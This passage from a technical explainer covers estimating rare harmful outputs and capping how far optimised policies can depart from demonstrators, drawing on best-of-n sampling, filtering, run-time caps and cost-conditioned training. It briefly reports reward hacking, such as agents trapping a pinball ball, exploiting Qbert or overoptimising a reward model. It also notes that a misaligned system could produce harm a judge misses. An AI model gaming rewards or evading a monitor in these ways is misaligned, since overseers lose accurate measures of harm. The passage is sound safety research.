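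Their results are also a reason to test more than a few situations. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more harmful. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. An estimate for one state and one target may be an equally poor guide to nearby states and targets.

Yang and colleagues instead adjust the model's weights until the event becomes common, while penalizing large changes from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. After training, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs. That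 is impressive at such low probabilities, but an error by a factor of 16 could hide a clear violation of a limit of 20.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use no proposal. Their method pauses the original model at intervals, copies the partial answers that seem likely to become harmful, and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weights of those it keeps so that the estimate is right on average, however badly it chooses what to copy. Individual estimates can still be poor. When the researchers grouped the partial answers at random, 91% of the estimates for one rare event were zero. With good grouping, the method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

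For an audit of hidden costs, the main advantage is that the auditor can change the definition of harm after sampling. Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of highly toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, estimates from two proposal-based methods were about 60% too low, while those from their own method were off by 1% to 14%. The proposals had concentrated on the original kind of harm and rarely produced milder harm.

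*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If a score has to pass five levels, and a tenth of the remaining cases pass each one, the event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, but no stage requires finding anything rarer than 1 in 10. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the highest risks found among the tested requests to the highest risks among up to a thousand times as many.

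Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the true probability of harm. In a test on Phi-4, the search gave a lower bound of 2 in 100 trillion. Plain sampling with the same small budget found nothing harmful and showed only that the probability was below about 0.26. A lower bound greater than the base rate times 1/p would prove that a policy violates the 1/p bound, but the method can't prove compliance, because the search may have missed most of the harmful probability.

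All these methods need a person or program to recognise harm in the output, so they miss the same kinds of harm as a review of the log. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, a language model, makes mistakes, and that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge doesn't detect.

### The experiments Marks proposed

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) proposes three experiments that would test some of this on policies that keep learning from their own episodes. The comparison group would include agents trained with other kinds of reinforcement learning and models fine-tuned with a KL penalty.

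One experiment extends the tomato-watering test, with its bucket trick, to other *gridworlds*, such as one where an agent can push a box into a corner and can't undo it. The experimenters first check that the trained policy behaves as well as its human demonstrators. They then let it learn online and record which bad behaviours appear and how soon. The first stage could also test the bound. The demonstrators never wear the bucket, so the limit on how often the policy wears it is zero, as with the horn.

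A second experiment repeats earlier work on training a model to summarise text. In that work, researchers trained a *reward model* to predict which summaries people prefer, then froze it and optimised hard against it. The resulting summaries scored well, but people disliked them. Marks wanted to know how quickly this happens when a policy is conditioned only on scoring in a high percentile, and expected exponential weighting to fail in much the same way as a KL penalty.

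This comes closest to testing hidden cost, since human readers can find faults that the score leaves out. The fault would have to be rare for the bound to rule anything out. A top-5% target allows at most 20 times the ordinary rate, so if 10% of ordinary summaries are bad, every summary could be bad without breaking the bound. If 0.2% contain a dangerous error, the limit is 4%, which readers could check with several hundred summaries.

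The last experiment uses Qbert, an Atari game with an exploit that gives unlimited points. Marks asked whether a policy that learns from its own play would discover the exploit, and how fast its use would spread. This would test whether such policies are less likely to find strategies that require many changes at once.

Five searches, three of preprints and two of the wider web, found no reports of these experiments and no measurements of a trained policy's likelihood ratios against 1/p. The searches weren't exhaustive, so such work may exist. The nearest matches were *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits the same family of gridworlds with language-model agents, and *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, which trained small Decision Transformers to avoid moving obstacles and observed how well they performed when given a high target reward. Papers such as Yang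 and Zhang's compare the achieved return with the target, which doesn't reveal the likelihood ratios. In 2021, Chen and colleagues called the errors that transformers make in such tasks, and their possible consequences, "underexplored", which still seems true of the 1/p bound.

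## Enforcing the bound when the learned policy breaks it

If an audit shows that a learned policy makes a harmful action hundreds of times as likely as the target allows, the operator can change what the network learns from or restrict its choices at run time without changing it. These remedies restore different limits, most of which are defined relative to a network's imitation of the demonstrators rather than the demonstrators themselves.

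| Remedy | Limit on the likelihood ratio | Compared with | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of n samples | n per selection | Learned base policy | n times the computation |
| Train only on the top fraction q of episodes | 1/q, plus learning error | Demonstrators | Most of the data |
| Cap each action's probability | 1/q per decision | Learned base policy | A second network and some return |
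| Cap the product over an episode | 1/q per episode | Learned base policy | Little freedom after bad luck |
| Ask for help when unsure | 1/q per decision | Demonstrators | Human help, and no practical algorithm yet |
| Condition on a measured cost, or search for safe targets | None | – | A way to measure the cost |

### Keeping the best of n samples

The simplest remedy is to drop the return token, draw n samples from the learned base policy, and use the one that scores highest. As with Jermyn's best-of-N answers, no outcome can become more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy, because the chance that any of the draws produces it is at most n times its base probability. This limit holds even if the scorer is badly wrong or malicious.

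When each sample is a whole text, or a whole plan for a deterministic simulator, n limits the ratio for the whole episode. A robot can't work ten real shifts and keep the best one. It could choose among n actions at every step, but the limit would then be multiplied by n at each step.

Best-of-n scores slightly lower than a quantilizer with the same limit. With a limit of 10, the best of ten samples averages the 91st percentile, while a 0.1-quantilizer averages the 95th. To get the quantilizer, the operator can keep drawing until a sample scores in the top tenth, which takes ten draws on average. The operator can condition on any other event in the same way, such as reaching a target return. Apart from errors in the learned base policy, the conditioning is exact, and no network has to learn to condition on rare returns.

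Very rare targets need a stopping rule. If the operator gives up after N draws and uses the last one whatever its score, a successful outcome has the likelihood ratio

(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

which is never more than N or 1/p, whichever is smaller. An impossible target then does no damage. Every draw fails, and the operator is left with an ordinary sample from the learned base policy, whereas a network that receives an impossible return as its input may do almost anything.

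None of this corrects errors in the learned base policy. If its training loss is 0.001 nats above the minimum, it may do harm in about one in a thousand samples, even though the demonstrators' rate was one in a million. The best of 100 samples could then be harmful 9.5% of the time. With the same excess loss, a return-conditioned network at a 1% target could do harm 9.6% of the time, so the worst case is about the same. The advantage of sampling is that an auditor can measure the learned base policy's harm rate once and multiply it by n to bound the harm rate under any scorer the operator tries later.

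#### What a flawed score costs

The scores usually come from a reward model, which makes mistakes, and selection favours samples the model overrates. The cost bound covers these mistakes too, because the squared error of a score is a non-negative cost. If the squared error averages ε² over ordinary samples, it averages at most n × ε² over samples chosen as the best of n, so the average error is at most ε√n. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.05, this limit is 0.5 for the best of 100.

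*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the resulting trade-off by bounding how far the chosen answer's true reward falls short of a good comparison policy's. One part of the bound shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other part grows as ε√n, and the paper constructs cases where the loss grows at about that rate. The best n balances the two parts, but it depends on quantities that an operator rarely knows and that change from prompt to prompt.

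How well best-of-n can do depends on *coverage*, the probability the base policy gives to good answers. Huang and colleagues measure it in two ways, using the average and the largest likelihood ratio of the comparison policy to the base policy. When the largest ratio is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best guarantee any algorithm can have, a shortfall proportional to ε. When only the average ratio is small, its guaranteed shortfall scales as ε^(2/3). If ε is 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

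Their alternative sets each answer's likelihood ratio directly:

ratio = max(0, estimated reward − cutoff) / d

The operator chooses d, and the software sets the cutoff so that the probabilities sum to one. It then draws samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1, no ratio can exceed 1 + 1/d, however many samples the software draws. For d = 0.1 the limit is 11, while a KL penalty of the same strength allows ratios up to about 22,000.

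In the experiments, the language model Phi-3-Mini answered school-level mathematics problems and other test questions, with 8,192 samples per question. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on the easiest mathematics set by 5.6% compared with a single sample, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, both methods raised accuracy on that set by 12% to 13%. The alternative had the higher average in 8 of 12 combinations of test and reward model, though many differences were within the noise. The comparison also somewhat favours the alternative, because the researchers picked its best setting of d and left n fixed.

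### Training only on selected demonstrations

A developer can also select episodes before training, by keeping only the top fraction q and training a network to imitate those. In a deterministic task, a perfect imitator of those episodes causes at most 1/q times as much harm as the demonstrators. Filtering also makes the training loss a better measure of errors on high-return episodes. A return-conditioned network can concentrate its errors at the requested return, where they barely affect the average loss, but a network trained on filtered data has its loss averaged over the selected episodes alone. In the earlier example, with a loss 0.001 nats above the minimum and a target in the top 1%, filtering lowers the ceiling on harm from 9.6% to about 0.14%. That is still 14 times the limit for a perfect imitator, and reaching the same loss is harder with a hundredth of the data.

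Carey tested filtering on three tasks in which the stated reward leaves something out.

| Task | Demonstrations | Stated reward | True performance | What a reward maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Distance covered plus time before falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
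| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

An experimenter played Mountain Car by hand. Carey and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper episodes in about four hours. The paper's episode counts for the two players add up to 100 fewer than its total. The pinball games came from a public collection of human play. For each task, Carey trained one network on all the demonstrations and others on the top 50%, 25%, 10% and 1%, with five training runs each. These percentages come from the plotted results, but the range in the paper's text is 12.5% to 50%.

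The filtered networks had higher true performance than the reward maximisers in all three tasks. In Hopper, training on the top 1% was also substantially better than plain imitation of everyone, but the milder filters made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the filtered networks did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where Carey's theorem gives a guarantee, since the hidden part of the reward there is a pure penalty. The disappointing result doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a minimum level of performance but not an improvement over imitation. The sampling and imitation errors that Carey warned about may explain the result. This is plausible because the top 10% of 380 games is only 38 games, and the top 1% is about four. The pinball networks' game scores also showed no clear trend as the filter became stricter,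 so filtering wasn't reliably raising even the stated reward it selected for.

The success in Hopper is also weak evidence for the limit. The demonstrators' forward-leaning episodes tended to be good, so the filter picked better examples to copy. The Hopper networks also output the average predicted movement at each joint instead of sampling, which removes any limit on likelihood ratios.

### Capping the ratio at run time

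If the developer wants to keep the return-conditioned network, the operator's software can compare its output with the learned base policy at every decision and cut back any action that exceeds the limit:

π_cap(a | s) = min(λ × π(a | s), β_est(a | s) / q)

Here β_est is the learned base policy. λ is the same for all actions, and the software raises it until the probabilities sum to one. In the example below, q is 0.1, so no action may become more than ten times as likely as it is under β_est.

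| Action | Learned base policy | Learned policy | Most the cap allows | Capped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.2 | No restriction | 0.283 |
| Less common | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.707 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

The learned policy made the rare action 300 times as likely as the learned base policy did. The cap cuts that action's probability to 0.01, and the other two actions share the remaining 0.99 in their original proportions, so λ is 0.99/0.7, or about 1.41. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and proves that, of all policies within the cap, the resulting policy minimizes the largest ratio of any action's probability to its probability under the learned policy.

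The cap would correct the robot that sprinted on 20% of its last deliveries, where the limit was 10%. If the software has the porters' true frequencies, the robot sprints on 10% of deliveries and takes the short cut on 40.5%. Its chance of arriving on time falls from 37% to 29%, about the same as under exact conditioning.

But the software normally has access only to the learned base policy. In the fire-door example, that policy makes a rare action twenty times too likely, so a limit of 20 allows the robot to leave the door open 4% of the time instead of 0.2%. The cap also can't raise the probability of a good action that the learned policy makes too unlikely, so it leaves a network that ignores its target return unchanged.

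The base policy in the formula doesn't have to be trained on the same data as the policy it caps. A hospital whose log includes shifts by both porters and an old autopilot could train the return-conditioned network on the whole log, train the base policy only on vetted porters, and use the base policy to cap the return-conditioned one. The robot could then learn from the autopilot's shifts without picking up its habits, except any to which the base policy mistakenly assigns too much probability.

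#### Sharing one limit across an episode

Even with a cap on each decision, the factors can multiply over an episode. *Anchored Decoding* addresses the same problem in language models that reproduce copyrighted text. It combines a capable "risky" model, trained on all kinds of text, with a small "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text. It draws each word from a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, choosing the weights to keep the KL divergence from the safe model within a budget.

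The software saves any budget a step doesn't use. It also reduces the budget at the start if the risky model assigns some words of the prompt much higher probability than the safe model does, which suggests that the risky model has memorised the source. Copying tends to begin early, and with a reduced budget the first words come almost entirely from the safe model.

A KL budget limits an average, so it doesn't by itself restore the 1/p bound. He and colleagues also describe a worst-case version, which applies the capping formula at each step and subtracts the logarithm of the step's largest ratio from the budget. If the total budget is log(1/q), no sequence can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the safe model. For a top-5% limit (q = 0.05) over 100 decisions, each decision adds 0.03 nats to the allowance. A policy that copies the base policy for 50 decisions could then make an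 action about 4.6 times as likely as the base policy does at the next decision.

Subtracting the largest log ratio from the budget at each step is stricter than necessary, because the policy may take a different action. The software could instead subtract the log ratio of the action taken, which adds to the budget when that action is less likely than under the base policy. If the software also caps the next step's log ratio at the remaining budget, the budget can never fall below zero, so the product of the ratios still can't exceed 1/q.

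This version also holds in random environments, because the environment's responses cancel out of the ratio. With a limit of 2 for the whole trip, it gives the same result at the broken lift as Kosoy's quantilal policy, without needing the transition probabilities. However, it doesn't plan how to use the limit over the trip and can use it up on early decisions that gain little.

He and colleagues tested the KL version on six pairs of models, using extracts from 16 copyrighted novels. For one pair, they combined Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and looked for settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two. With the best such settings, the combined model scored 0.53 for factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 0.09 and 3.0 for the safe model alone. Generation took about 1.1 times as long. The worst-case version had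 a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version, but it was less factually accurate.

Copying fell in these tests, but the formal guarantee alone would have allowed a great deal of it. The smallest budget tested was 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 20 nats in total, which gives a ratio limit of e^20, or about 485 million. He and colleagues also warn that the safe model's predictions may differ from the risky model's because the risky model has learned a rare fact. A hospital would face the same problem if its best porter had found a good route that nobody else used.

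#### A calibrated gate for continuous actions

*Diffusion policies* produce a continuous action, such as a set of joint torques, by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. *Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies* (Sun and Cheng, 2026) trains one with two outputs. The first imitates all the recorded actions, and the second imitates only the 20% with the highest estimated advantage. Over the denoising steps, the software adds up the log likelihood ratio between the two outputs, and it moves the action towards the second only when the total passes a threshold.

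Although this gate uses a likelihood ratio, it doesn't cap how likely an action can become. Its threshold controls the rate of false alarms, where the total crosses it even though the ordinary output is the right explanation. If an operator sets the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the second output does harm whenever the gate opens, false alarms alone could cause harm in one run out of a thousand. That is a thousand times the rate of demonstrators who do harm once in a million runs. The gate also doesn't limit harm when it opens correctly.

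The calibration has limited precision. Sun and Cheng use 3,000 to 5,000 simulated runs, and with 5,000 their theorem guarantees, at 95% confidence, only that the false-alarm rate is within 1.9 percentage points of the chosen rate. The lowest rate they test is 0.1%, so at that setting the theorem guarantees only a rate of at most about 2%.

The gate often kept actions closer to the data. On one Hopper dataset, 1.8% of its actions were far from any recorded in similar states, compared with 6.3% for a standard method that follows a Q-function. The gate's return was lower, at 329 against 363. On one Walker dataset the gate was worse on both measures, with 10.8% of its actions far from the data against 5.3%, and a return of 568 against 2,282.

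### Asking for help when unsure

A cap relative to the learned base policy fails when that policy gives too much probability to something the demonstrators never do. Cohen and colleagues, who showed that a KL penalty fails for the same reason, propose an imitator that errs toward giving too little probability instead. It keeps a set of hypotheses about the demonstrators that are still plausible enough given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

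If the true description of the demonstrators is in the set, the imitator never overestimates the probability of any action. The set is wide enough to keep the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, for all time, if the threshold for dropping hypotheses is below δ times the weight that the imitator first gave the truth. Any KL budget relative to this imitator then holds relative to the demonstrators as well. The same reasoning applies to likelihood ratios. If β_low(a) is the imitator's output, then

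π(a) ≤ β_low(a) / q ≤ β(a) / q

so capping against β_low restores the original bound, with the real demonstrators as the base policy.

Suppose two hypotheses about the porters remain. One gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, and the other gives them 0.95, 0.05 and 0. The lowest probabilities for each action are 0.90, 0.05 and 0, so the imitator asks for help 5% of the time. A policy with a cap of ten could give the second action at most 0.5 and the third nothing. If the learned policy's probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the capping formula gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the robot doesn't need help. In general, a capped policy has to ask only when the lowest probabilities add up to less than q or when the learned policy gives no probability to the actions that remain. A looser cap therefore needs less human help but permits more harm.

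Requests for help become rarer over time, but perhaps slowly. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the sum of the cubes of the imitator's help probabilities over all time is finite. The probability could therefore fall as slowly as t^(−0.34), where t is the number of steps, and still be near 1% after a million steps. Somebody would have to stay available to help for as long as the robot runs.

The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute this imitator. Its hypotheses include every computable description of the demonstrators, and no known method approximates that set faithfully, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the idea. They suggest that training several networks separately might be a step towards such an approximation. For the fire door, the lowest estimate among five networks might be 0.0003 instead of 0.002, which would lower the capped rate from 4% to 0.6%, still above the correct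 limit of 0.2%. Networks trained on the same log may also all overestimate the probability of the same action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse the approach where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

### When the cost is known and measured

If the log records a cost, such as the number of breakages in each shift, a developer can train the network on two targets and ask for a high return and a low cost. The event is then the combination of the two. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in nearly deterministic environments the mismatch between targets and results grows as the combination becomes rarer in the data. Their printed inequality for cost limits how far the result can fall below its target. Safety requires a limit on how far the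 cost can rise above its target, which the same argument should also provide.

Bai and colleagues' result explains why return-conditioned policies can exceed their cost target when safe, high-scoring episodes are scarce. Policies can also exceed it because ordinary training teaches them to match the target, whereas the operator means it as a ceiling. Their algorithm, RCDT, gives more weight in training to episodes with high returns and low costs, adds a term that favours actions with high estimated value, and penalises expected cost. The penalty grows while the estimated cost is above a reference level and shrinks when it falls below. In tests using one network for several cost limits, Bai and colleagues report better trade-offs between return and cost than earlier methods achieved.

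Wachi and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and search for better targets. A policy's actual cost can be above its target, below it, or above it in some ranges and below it in others. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL, therefore runs the policy in the real environment and fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of a smooth function that also estimates its own uncertainty. It predicts the return and cost that each pair of targets would produce, and the search uses the model's uncertainty to avoid targets whose cost might exceed the limit.

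This is practical because the search adjusts only two numbers. Wachi and colleagues' theorem on the gap between targets and results also implies, under suitable conditions, that the gap changes smoothly from one target to the next, so an episode at one target gives information about nearby targets. They prove that, with high probability, the search finds nearly optimal targets without breaking the cost limit while searching. In their experiments, it did better than the comparison methods on both reward and safety.

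Neither method covers a cost that nobody measures. Adding a second target can weaken the protection against such costs, because the combined event is rarer. Suppose 10% of shifts reach the target return, and 5% of those have no breakages. The combination then has a probability of 0.005, so the 1/p limit for every other kind of harm rises from 10 to 200. Some unmeasured harms will fall along with breakages, for example if both come from rushing, but others may rise, as they would if porters avoided breakages on fast shifts by propping fire doors open. The search for targets doesn't account for unmeasured costs either, so it selects a target that earns slightly more at the same measured cost, regardless of any other harm.

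An operator worried about both measured and unmeasured costs can run a cost-conditioned policy under a cap. The two targets then deal with breakages, while the cap limits how far unmeasured harms can rise above their rate under the learned base policy. The operator should search for targets with the cap in place, because capping changes the return and measured cost that each target produces.
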